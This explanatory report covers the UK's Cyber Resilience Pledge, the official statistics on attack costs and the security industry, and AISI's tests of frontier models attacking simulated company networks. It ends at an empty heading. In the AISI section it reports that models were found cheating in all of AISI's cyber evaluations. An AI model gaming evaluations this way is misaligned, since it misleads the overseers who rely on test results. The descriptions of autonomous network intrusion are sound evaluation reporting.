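# The UK's Cyber Resilience Pledge and its call to businesses to defend against AI-enabled attacks

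## What the government asked of businesses, and when

On 12 May 2026 the UK government urged businesses to sign the Cyber Resilience Pledge, a voluntary scheme. An organisation's chair or chief executive signs the pledge, which commits the organisation to three actions: making cyber security a matter for its board, pressing its suppliers to hold a basic security certificate, and joining the free warning service of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. A firm that signs but does not carry out the actions risks little more than removal from the public list.

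Ministers said the need was urgent because of AI. According to the UK government's press release that day, *Government steps up action to strengthen cyber defences*, a new generation of AI models was helping criminals find weaknesses in software and attack at a speed and scale that would have been impossible a year earlier. Ministers cited research on Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. They were concerned about AI-enabled cyber attacks, in which an AI model does or speeds up part of the work, such as finding weaknesses, writing code or deceiving staff.

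The announcement was also meant to promote the cyber security industry. The government published figures the same day showing that the industry's revenue had risen 11% to £14.7 billion, and ministers encouraged chief executives to buy from British start-ups. Ministers also confirmed that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the security of essential and digital services, would continue through Parliament.

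### Five basic terms and one attack

The NCSC's *Advent Glossary* (2018) defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in software, a system or a process that an attacker may try to use. A patch is the update that removes it. In the Ministry of Justice glossary, phishing means mass emails that ask for sensitive information, direct the reader to a fake website or request money. An earlier NCSC glossary (2016) defines ransomware as malicious software that makes data or systems unusable until the victim pays. A firm's supply chain consists of the businesses that sell it goods, software and services, and their suppliers.

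In August 2022, attackers broke into the systems of Advanced Computer Software Group, which supplies software to the National Health Service (NHS). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, later fined the company £3.07 million. The ICO's *Advanced Computer Software Group Limited* (2025) traces the break-in to a customer account without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. An attacker could get into such an account by sending a phishing email that tricks one user into giving up a password.

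The hackers then mounted a ransomware attack. News reports at the time said it disrupted NHS 111, the health service's advice line, and left healthcare staff unable to open patient records. The attackers took personal information about 79,404 people, including instructions for getting into the homes of 890 who were receiving care there, according to the ICO's *Software provider fined £3m following 2022 ransomware attack* (2025). The regulator also criticised the company's patching and its failure to scan thoroughly for vulnerabilities. The NCSC had already warned about one publicly known vulnerability, ZeroLogon, but there was no evidence that the company had patched it on the affected server, according to Slaughter and May's note, *ICO ransomware fine cut from £6m to £3.07m for NHS SaaS provider*.

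The pledge covers suppliers because an attack that exploited ordinary weaknesses at one supplier harmed the health service. That attack came well before the AI models that ministers cited in 2026.

### The three actions

The UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge*, the scheme's official page, sets out what a signatory commits to do:

1. **Board responsibility.** The organisation carries out every action in the Cyber Governance Code of Practice (the Code), the government's voluntary code on what boards and directors should do about cyber risk, and all its board members take the NCSC's training.
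2. **Early Warning.** The organisation registers for Early Warning, the NCSC's free service that tells registered UK organisations about suspicious activity on their networks.
3. **Suppliers.** The organisation checks which suppliers hold Cyber Essentials, the government-backed certificate showing that five basic technical controls are in place, and decides according to risk which of them must have it.

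Each action has steps with deadlines of one to three months, and signatories also agree to publish their declaration and report on progress every year.

Official summaries of the third action are often stricter than the commitment. In its May press release, the government said without qualification that the action required certification across supply chains. The text that a chair or chief executive signs is more flexible. Under the UK government's *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge Information Pack* (2026), a board may decide not to require the certificate from some suppliers if this fits the organisation's risk appetite and it obtains adequate assurance by other means. The signed text is therefore the better guide for a firm planning the work or an outsider judging it.

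### From a letter in October to a launch in July

The pledge was neither announced nor launched in May 2026, though many reports give that date. ITPro's *UK's Cyber Resilience Pledge gathers momentum as 60 firms sign up*, for example, says ministers announced it in May. The government caused some of the confusion. In a newsletter of 21 May, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), which then ran the scheme, said the government "has launched" the pledge, but also said in the same item that the formal launch would come in the summer.

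| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | Ministers write to leading companies with three requests |
| 15 April 2026 | Ministers publish an open letter to businesses about AI and cyber attacks |
| 22 April 2026 | The Security Minister announces the pledge at the CYBERUK conference |
| 12 May 2026 | Ministers urge businesses across the economy to sign |
| 7 July 2026 | The government formally launches the pledge at 10 Downing Street |
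| Late July 2026 | Responsibility passes from DSIT to the new Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) |

The scheme began with the October letter, the UK government's *Ministerial letter on cyber security to leading UK companies* (2025). It went to every company in the FTSE 350, the 350 largest companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, and to some other large firms. Three cabinet ministers, including the Chancellor of the Exchequer, signed it along with the Security Minister and the heads of the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. The timing owed much to cyber incidents at well-known companies that year. Bloomberg's *UK Warns CEOs of Cyber Threat After 50% Spike in Big Attacks* (2025) places the letter after a run of incidents at firms including Jaguar Land Rover and Marks and Spencer.

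The UK government's *Ministerial letter on cyber security* (2025) asked companies to use the Code, join Early Warning and require Cyber Essentials of their suppliers, noting that just 14% of UK businesses assessed the cyber risks posed by their immediate suppliers. It also asked boards to rehearse how they would keep operating and rebuild after a destructive attack, and to put the Cyber Essentials controls in place on their companies' own systems. The pledge turned the three main requests into a public commitment with deadlines. It has no separate action for a company's own systems, and a firm can sign without holding a Cyber Essentials certificate itself.

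Dan Jarvis, then Security Minister, announced the pledge in Glasgow on 22 April. Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, said that the government was asking every major organisation to sign and would launch the scheme in the summer. The cyber security minister, Baroness Lloyd, had already written to the heads of more than 180 leading businesses, according to the UK government press release for the speech. The declaration went online the day of the speech, so firms could commit more than two months before the launch. The deadlines run from the date each organisation signs, so the first annual updates will fall due at different times in 2027, from the spring onwards.

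The government launched the pledge at a Downing Street reception with about 70 founding signatories. It had meant to publish its National Cyber Action Plan, a wider programme for defending the economy, the day before, but postponed the plan when the prime minister, Keir Starmer, resigned, as The Record's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* reported. The pledge, which was supposed to be a central pillar of the plan, went ahead without it. Martin (2026) reported in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* that the plan had still not appeared by late November and that officials were aiming for 9 December.

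### How AI became the argument for the pledge

Ministers did not choose the three actions with AI in mind. The signatories of the October letter wrote that the actions were "based on learnings from previous attacks", and the government repeated that explanation in the pledge's information pack in April 2026. Neither document mentions AI. In the pack, the government bases its case on the cost of attacks, the growing use of suppliers as a way in, and the benefits to a firm's reputation. The UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge declaration* (2026) opens by linking the commitments to the letter of 13 October.

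On 15 April, a week before the pledge, the Technology Secretary and the Security Minister responded to Anthropic's recent announcement of Mythos with an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They wrote that serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI models were becoming able to do the same work. AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had previously assessed. It also estimated that the capabilities of the most advanced models were doubling every four months, compared with an earlier figure of eight months.

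The ministers advised organisations to protect themselves against AI-driven threats with the same measures that the government already recommended against traditional ones. Their list was close to the October one: attention from the board, Cyber Essentials, and NCSC advice including Early Warning. The main change was in emphasis, as they now told businesses to get certified themselves before looking to their suppliers. A week later, Jarvis used the AI argument to introduce the pledge, telling the conference that AI was finding vulnerabilities in critical systems faster than any human team could patch them.

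There is a reasonable case for keeping the old list. If AI mostly helps criminals exploit unpatched software, weak passwords and careless suppliers more quickly, businesses still need to fix the same weaknesses, but sooner. At the July launch, the government again advised the same basic measures, with greater urgency, in a DSIT press release reproduced in IFA Magazine's *Businesses sign up to Govt's Cyber Resilience Pledge*.

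The pledge is less consistent with the May announcement, in which ministers warned that "traditional cyber protections alone are no longer enough" and told organisations to invest in systems that limit the damage once an attacker has got in. They gave the example of memory-safe systems, which rule out a common class of programming error. None of the pledge's three actions requires signatories to buy or build such systems. The two are compatible if the basic measures are necessary but not sufficient, and the government does say in its information pack that the pledge cannot guarantee protection and that signatories should take further measures. But ministers drew up the three actions for earlier attacks, and a board that signs because of what it has heard about Mythos is committing only to those actions.

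### Who is responsible

DSIT created the pledge and, until July 2026, also housed AISI, so one department handled both the scheme and the AI evidence for it. This ended when Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister and abolished DSIT. The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026) reports that cyber policy went to DCMS, science to the business department, and AI policy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet confirms that AISI also moved to the Cabinet Office.

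The move from DSIT to DCMS changes little for firms. They now send signed declarations to the cyber security team at DCMS, which is largely the old DSIT team. DCMS (2026) said in its September newsletter that the team had brought its people and funding with it. Baroness Lloyd remained the minister for cyber security. The information pack now names DCMS but keeps its April date, and older documents that refer to DSIT concern the same scheme.

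The NCSC remained part of GCHQ, with a remit to help businesses, the public sector and individuals protect the online services and devices they depend on. It supports the pledge by providing Early Warning and the board training, and its experts developed Cyber Essentials. It does not run the pledge, and DCMS keeps the list of signatories.

The split may affect policy more than paperwork. The Record noted that it separated AI security work from the cyber brief for the first time, and people in the industry warned that the government was giving up the old department's main strength. The government has said it may revise the three actions after twelve months. If it wants to include AI in them, DCMS will need evidence from an institute that now belongs to another department. So far DCMS has added to the scheme without changing its terms. On 3 November, DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security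 protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) offered free Cyber Essentials certification to groups of small and medium-sized suppliers that signatories refer.

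## What the official figures on attacks, costs and the security industry measure

In the government's annual survey, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack. The NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025. Attacks cost businesses an estimated £14.7 billion a year, the same amount that the cyber security industry earns. Different teams produced these four official figures by different methods, and some rest on much weaker evidence than others.

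### The Breaches Survey

The broadest source is DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an annual study that the department commissions with the Home Office. The research company Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses, mostly by telephone, between August and December 2025. It weighted the answers to represent UK businesses, excluding sole traders and businesses with no IT or online presence. Ipsos also held 44 longer interviews with organisations that had taken part.

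Of the businesses surveyed, 43% said they had experienced a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, which would amount to about 612,000 businesses across the UK. The proportion rises with size, from 42% of micro businesses (one to nine employees) and 46% of small ones (10 to 49) to 65% of medium-sized ones (50 to 249) and 69% of large ones (250 or more). Part of the difference may be because smaller firms have weaker monitoring and fail to notice some attacks. The sample contained only 155 large businesses, so the 69% has a margin of error of at least seven percentage points.

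The survey counts unsuccessful attacks. Its definition of phishing covers staff receiving fraudulent emails, so a business where an employee spotted and deleted one is among the 43% that reported an attack. Phishing affected 88% of these businesses, and 51% experienced only phishing. Without the phishing-only cases, the proportion of businesses reporting an attack falls to about 21%. Only 19% of the businesses that reported an attack suffered a listed harm, such as stolen money or temporary loss of access to files. That is about 8% of all businesses, which is a better guide than the 43% to how many were harmed. However, the survey misses attacks that businesses did not detect or chose not to report.

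The headline figure fell from 50% in 2023/24 to 43% in 2024/25 and then stayed at 43%. It cannot be compared with figures for earlier years because the question changed. The share of businesses reporting ransomware fell from 3% to 1%, although it was 7% among large businesses.

There are some signs that attacks are doing more damage. Among affected businesses, 5% lost revenue or share value, up from 2% a year earlier, and the share that got back to normal within a day fell from 92% to 87%. *The value of resilience*, a UK government report on financial services, concludes from UK surveys, NCSC data and other research that attacks are becoming more severe. The Breaches Survey only partly supports this, since the share of affected businesses suffering any listed harm rose from 16% to 19%, a change that is not statistically significant.

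DSIT's survey also provides a baseline for judging the pledge, since Ipsos finished the fieldwork about four months before ministers announced the scheme. At that time, 68% of large businesses had a board member responsible for cyber security, compared with 31% of all businesses. Of large businesses, 48% reviewed the risks posed by their immediate suppliers, compared with 15% overall. Only 16% of businesses had heard of the Code, which signatories now promise to carry out in full.

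### The NCSC's incident counts

The NCSC's figures come from its own casework. Its annual review recorded 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week*. The agency classed 18 of the 429 incidents it handled as "highly significant", its second-highest category, meaning they could have had a serious impact on essential services. The number of highly significant incidents was almost 50% higher than in the previous year.

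According to Slaughter and May's *Same warnings, same threats, bigger consequences*, an incident counts as nationally significant only if it has caused sustained disruption to essential services or affected national security. Such incidents are therefore rare and serious, whereas a business can count in the Breaches Survey because of a single fraudulent email.

The NCSC's totals depend on which victims come forward and how its staff grade each case. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agency received 1,727 reports that year, about a quarter of which became incidents needing its support. The jump from 89 to 204 may partly reflect more victims asking for help, or officials grading borderline cases differently, but it isn't possible to tell how much from the totals alone.

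In a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations around it in the year to May 2026. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* adds that the NCSC believed about three-quarters were linked to states. This count covers a different set of incidents from the earlier figure of 204, so the similar totals do not show that attacks have levelled off. The share linked to states also shows that the NCSC's caseload extends well beyond the criminals whom ministers described when they promoted the pledge.

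The survey could hardly have picked up the rise in the NCSC's count, which more than doubled while the survey's headline figure did not change. The UK has 8,335 large businesses, according to figures in the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026). If all 204 incidents had struck different large businesses, a sample of 155 would have included about four of those businesses, compared with about two at the previous year's rate. A difference that small would fall within the margin of error.

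### What the attack figures can show about AI

Neither source shows how many attacks involved AI. DSIT sorts attacks into types such as phishing, impersonation, ransomware and denial of service (flooding a website or service so that it slows or fails), but has no category for AI-enabled attacks. Adding one would not help much, because someone who receives a fraudulent email usually cannot tell whether a person or an AI model wrote it. The NCSC's headline categories describe how serious an incident was, not how the attacker carried it out.

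In the longer interviews, most organisations did not know of any attempted attack that had used AI, but they assumed criminals were using it, for example to write phishing emails with fewer grammatical mistakes. Some felt phishing had become easier for attackers and more frequent. But in the survey, the share of businesses reporting phishing fell from 42% in 2023/24 to 38%. The researchers could not tell whether interviewees noticed more phishing because there were more attacks or because software had become better at spotting them.

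The figures in the NCSC's annual review stop in August 2025 and the survey's in December 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Horne's figure covers the year to May 2026, nearly all of it before the announcement. These figures therefore cannot be used to confirm or refute what ministers said in spring 2026 about the newest models. The evidence for those statements comes from tests of the models and from individual attacks.

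The survey's new questions about AI concern businesses' own use of it. In the survey, 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24% of those had any practices for managing the security risks.

### How KPMG reached £14.7 billion

DSIT's *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* puts the average cost of a significant attack on a business at almost £195,000 and the yearly cost to the UK at £14.7 billion. Dividing the yearly cost by the average cost gives about 75,000 significant attacks a year. KPMG, the accounting and consultancy firm that did the work, used a higher number in its *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* (2025), where 84,708 businesses suffer a significant attack each year.

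KPMG calculated the total in two parts, starting with the cost of an attack. It found too little UK data, so it took its costs from a 2022 study by the research firm Cyentia, which used publicly reported incidents from 2012 to 2021. About 1,800 of these had a cost attached. About 74% of the organisations in the sample were in the United States and 9% were in Europe. KPMG assumed that a British business would lose as much as an American one because it considered the two economies similar and thought they used much the same software. Accidental disclosures, such as leaving a database open to the public, make up 23% of the incidents, though few people would call them attacks.

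KPMG used the 2024 edition of the Breaches Survey to estimate the number of attacks. It counted a business as the victim of a significant attack if the business had suffered a listed harm and put the cost at £500 or more. It then applied the resulting percentages to the number of UK businesses of each size. Multiplying the number of victims by the average cost gives the totals in the last column.

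| Size of business | Share hit in a year | Businesses hit | Average cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 2.9% | 70,242 | £152,766 | £10.7bn |
| Small | 4.3% | 10,357 | £236,832 | £2.5bn |
| Medium | 6.6% | 2,880 | £216,818 | £0.6bn |
| Large | 10.9% | 1,229 | £712,349 | £0.9bn |
| All | 3.1% | 84,708 | about £173,000 | £14.7bn |

As the table shows, simple division gives the wrong number of attacks because the published average of £194,729 reflects the US mix of victims, in which larger firms make up more of the total. With the British mix, the average falls to about £173,000.

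KPMG describes its results as indicative only and warns that the £14.7 billion estimate may be too high, because the survey could overstate the number of significant attacks.

KPMG applied the Breaches Survey's percentages to 2.7 million businesses, a count that includes businesses with no employees. The survey represents only the businesses with at least one employee, of which there are about 1.4 million. Applying the same percentages and costs to those businesses gives a total cost of about £8.5 billion.

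The model's average costs are also a poor match for the businesses it applies them to. It counts any business that lost at least £500, but assigns each one an average cost taken from incidents serious enough to have become public. This matters most for micro businesses, which account for 73% of the total. The model estimates that 70,000 of them lost an average of £153,000 each. In Cyentia's data, the micro category stops at a turnover of about £650,000, so even the largest firm in it would be losing nearly a quarter of a year's sales.

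Businesses themselves report far smaller losses. In the 2025/26 survey, the median cost of the most disruptive attack was £0. Among micro and small businesses whose attack had done some harm, the median was £560, and 95% put the cost at £14,440 or less. KPMG argues, reasonably, that many firms do not track these costs and that a sample survey will miss rare disasters. Even so, its average for a micro business is more than ten times that £14,440 figure.

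A third problem, by contrast, biases KPMG's total downwards. KPMG's average is a geometric mean, which multiplies all the costs together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of attacks. This stops a few enormous losses from dominating the result. If one attack costs £10,000 and another costs £1 million, the ordinary average is £505,000 and the geometric mean is £100,000. The geometric mean is a sensible guide to what a typical victim loses, but multiplying it by the number of attacks underestimates the total loss. In this example it gives £200,000, when the two firms actually lost £1.01 million. The model also leaves out firms' spending on protection and most of the knock-on losses to suppliers and customers.

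KPMG checked its results against other evidence, and confidential figures on attacks against state schools were in line with its estimate for education. But estimates for ransomware vary widely. KPMG's average is about £210,000, while one industry report gives a median of £17,000 and another a median recovery cost of just under £500,000. It would be safer to say that attacks cost UK businesses billions of pounds a year than to quote £14.7 billion as a measurement.

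The research does not show whether AI has made attacks more costly. DSIT and KPMG included this question as a low priority, but the literature review found no information on it. The cost data end in 2021, so neither the model nor a later estimate using the same data could capture any effect of recent AI models.

### Marks and Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover

Average costs are least useful for the attacks that boards fear most. Slaughter and May put the cost of the 2025 ransomware attack on Marks and Spencer at more than £300 million, over 300 times KPMG's average of £919,026 for a large retailer.

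The September 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover was even more damaging. It cost an estimated £1.9 billion and put thousands of jobs at risk, according to RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy*, and the government provided a £1.5 billion loan guarantee. The cost estimate is more than twice the £0.9 billion that KPMG's method gives for all large businesses in a year. The comparison is rough because it is unclear how much of the £1.9 billion comes from losses at suppliers and other firms.

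The Office for National Statistics found that the fall in car manufacturing after the attack reduced GDP in September by 0.17%, according to a government answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime*.

KPMG's source shows that losses vary widely. In manufacturing, the geometric mean loss was about £330,000, but one incident in twenty cost £76 million or more. In retail, the figures were about £250,000 and £37 million. Both British attacks cost far more than these amounts.

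The Breaches Survey is no better at capturing such losses, because a random sample will rarely include the few companies that suffer them. If the sample did include one, that company would distort the average and might be identifiable from it. This is partly why DSIT stopped publishing average costs in the 2025/26 edition and now gives medians and percentiles.

Most large companies could absorb a loss of £195,000, but Jaguar Land Rover's losses were large enough that the government stepped in. A board deciding how much to spend on protection would therefore do better to estimate what several weeks without its main systems would cost than to start from £195,000.

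### How the government measures the security industry

The industry figures that ministers published on 12 May come from the 2026 sectoral analysis, which Ipsos and the consultancy Perspective Economics produced for DSIT. Official statistics have no separate category for cyber security firms, so the researchers compile their own list. They start with the previous year's list and add candidates from company records, websites, regional industry groups and government programmes. They then check several thousand candidates and keep those that are registered in the UK, appear to be active, sell cyber security products or services, and have identifiable revenue or staff in the UK. In 2026 they counted 2,603 firms.

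The researchers estimate revenue firm by firm. For companies that sell only cyber security, they use published accounts where these exist. For companies that also sell other things, such as large consultancies and telecoms groups, they multiply total revenue by the share they attribute to cyber security. Many smaller firms do not publish their revenue, so the researchers multiply the number of employees by a typical revenue per employee. They also fill gaps with a survey of 230 firms. The £14.7 billion is therefore a mixture of accounts and estimates, though 70% of it comes from 240 large companies, 87 of which have their headquarters abroad.

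| Measure | 2025 analysis | 2026 analysis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £13.2bn | £14.7bn | +11% |
| Firms | 2,165 | 2,603 | +20% |
| Jobs (full-time equivalent) | 67,300 | 69,600 | +3% |
| Gross value added | £7.8bn | £9.1bn | +17% |
| Investment in specialist firms | £206m | £184m | −11% |
| Firms selling security for AI | 66 | 111 | +68% |
| Revenue per firm | £6.1m | £5.7m | −7% |

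The 11% growth in revenue is not adjusted for inflation, so real growth was lower. The 11% figure is also close to the industry's average growth of 10.7% a year since 2020. Most of the accounts cover the financial year 2024/25, and much of the work took place in 2024. The growth therefore had little to do with the attacks on Marks and Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover, and nothing to do with Mythos.

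Gross value added, which is broadly profits plus pay, grew faster than revenue, but employment grew by only 3%, the lowest rate since the series began in 2018. Investment in specialist firms has fallen every year since 2021, when it was just over £1 billion. Four years later it was less than a fifth of that, while ministers were encouraging chief executives to buy from British start-ups.

The number of firms is the least reliable sign of growth. The UK government's analysis attributes the increase of 438 firms to a mix of new companies, existing companies that had begun selling cyber security, and better detection. The researchers had searched more websites and used new clues, such as whether a firm held a Cyber Essentials certificate. The analysis does not give the number of firms in each group.

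The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2025* (2025) recorded an increase of only 74 firms, or 3.5%. If the true number had grown at the same rate again, it would have risen by about 76, and the other 360 or so firms added to the count would be ones that the researchers had previously missed or that had moved into the field. This calculation is only illustrative, since real growth may have sped up. But a jump to 20% in a year when employment barely grew suggests that much of the increase came from better counting.

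This would also explain most of the fall in revenue per firm. Micro firms make up 58% of the list and earn an average of about £166,000 from cyber security. Adding several hundred of them lowers the average sharply, even if no existing firm loses business. The same effect would help explain why the average cyber security team shrank from 31 people to 27.

Better counting probably had less effect on total revenue, but it may have had some. Small firms' revenue rose by 61%, from £790 million to £1,269 million, which accounts for almost a third of the industry's growth. Average revenue per small firm rose by only about 25%. The rest of the increase came from more small firms on the list, some of which may have been trading before they were added.

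The number of firms selling security for AI rose by 68% to 111. These firms protect AI systems, for example by testing whether a company's chatbot will give away confidential data, which is a different service from defending a business against criminals who use AI. Only 32 of them specialise in this work, and together those 32 earn about £69 million, less than 0.5% of the industry's revenue. The other 79 offer it alongside other services.

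### Two figures of £14.7 billion

The cost of attacks and the revenue of the security industry are both £14.7 billion by coincidence. KPMG calculated the cost by combining mostly American losses from 2012 to 2021 with British survey data. Ipsos and Perspective Economics calculated the revenue by adding up the sales of 2,603 firms. The industry's revenue was £13.2 billion a year earlier.

The two figures also don't show that British businesses spend as much on protection as they lose to attacks, because much of the industry's revenue comes from other customers. The UK government's analysis quotes separate trade statistics that put cyber security exports at £8.6 billion in 2024. If those statistics cover roughly the same firms, more than half of the industry's sales are to customers abroad. Public bodies awarded cyber security contracts worth £1.5 billion in 2025. The revenue figure also leaves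 out what businesses spend on their own security staff.

Higher industry revenue also does not show that firms are safer. Some of the industry's income comes from helping victims recover, so more attacks can increase sales. Firms may also buy a product or a certificate mainly to satisfy a customer. One small security company told the researchers that 90% of its clients came because they needed something for a contract, and "almost never because they want to improve cyber security". The pledge could add to such sales by encouraging large companies to ask more of their suppliers, but the extra revenue would not show whether the purchases had stopped any attacks.

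Evidence on businesses' security practices is more useful than figures on the industry's growth, and those practices have not improved consistently as the industry has grown. In the 2025/26 Breaches Survey, the share of small businesses that had carried out a cyber security risk assessment fell from 48% to 41%, and the share with a business continuity plan that covered cyber security fell from 53% to 44%, according to DSIT. Micro businesses improved in some respects, with 43% requiring two-factor authentication, up from 35%.

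## What AI has changed about attacks on businesses

In May 2026 the UK government said new AI models were letting criminals find vulnerabilities and attack at a speed and scale impossible a year earlier. The claim that the models can do this is well supported, but public evidence that criminals were using them this way became strong only in the autumn, when the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Even then, the attackers were using cheap, widely available tools to exploit old weaknesses.

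### AISI's tests of Mythos and GPT-5.5

AISI tests AI models' hacking ability in two ways. In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Each task covers a narrow skill, such as attacking a website. In a cyber range, the model attacks a simulated network and has to link many steps, as a real intruder would.

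No model could complete expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well, with an expert-level pass rate of 71.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The same article gives rates of 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview's 68.6% is a few points below its April score, so small gaps between models mean little.

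The Last Ones is a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

GPT-5.5 soon followed, finishing in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic had estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities, but AISI published the GPT-5.5 result about three weeks after the Mythos announcement.

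In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be chance. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, a clearer sign of progress because no model had finished it before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The version AISI tested in April had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of Cooling Tower's network.

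The four-month doubling time in the ministers' April letter appears to refer to AISI's estimates of the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with an estimate of every eight months made three months earlier. At the newer rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, rather than less than threefold.

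Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, though the tests could not measure by how much. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI could not tell whether the two models' results reflected a faster trend or a one-time jump.

These results have a serious limitation for businesses, because the test networks, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, are small and have no active defenders. AISI also gives the model access to the network at the start and does not penalise it for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Press coverage of GPT-5.5, such as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, included the same caveat.

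AISI's scores could also be too low or too high. It capped the computing used on each attempt, and the models were still improving when they reached the cap, so a criminal with more money might get further. But AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that cheats can pass a task without the skill it is meant to measure.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos as unique, but it should not reassure businesses, because it means the same ability was available from two companies within a month. The Decoder reports AISI's view that such skills increasingly come from general improvements in programming and in working without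 supervision. If so, better general-purpose models will tend to be better at hacking even when nobody trains them for it.

### Newer models against a hardened network

AISI's harder test, Zero Energy, published on 1 December 2026, removed some of these limitations. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. SpecterOps, a US security firm, helped AISI build it, and the NCSC helped review the design of its defences. The network's protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that monitors individual machines for malicious activity, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). AISI did not plant a route for an attacker to find, as it had in The Last Ones.

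AISI gave the models no guidance beyond the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, although more time or computing power might have helped.

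| Simulated network | Model | Successful attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | No active defences |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | No active defences |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 in AISI's May figures | No active defences |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | No active defences |
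| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Automated tools, no security team |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Automated tools, no security team |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Automated tools, no security team |

The two Astra models got through by forming hypotheses about the network, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. This struck AISI, which had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected the range to stay difficult for some time, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

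The five-hour figure in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) comes from the model's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Even the median cost is tiny compared with what ransomware gangs demand. At the median cost, attacking 100 similar networks would cost about $17,000.

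However, Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company network in several ways. Nobody monitored or responded to alerts. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches issued from September 2026 onwards. A set-up mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. The network had no cloud services or real users, which left an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through.

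AISI also tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public versions. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions on help with higher-risk cyber work, and it vets users who want broader access, so a criminal with an ordinary account does not get the model that AISI tested. The results still show what an attacker could do with an unrestricted model of this strength. AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling" because more computing power or human direction could improve them.

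### What attackers have done with AI

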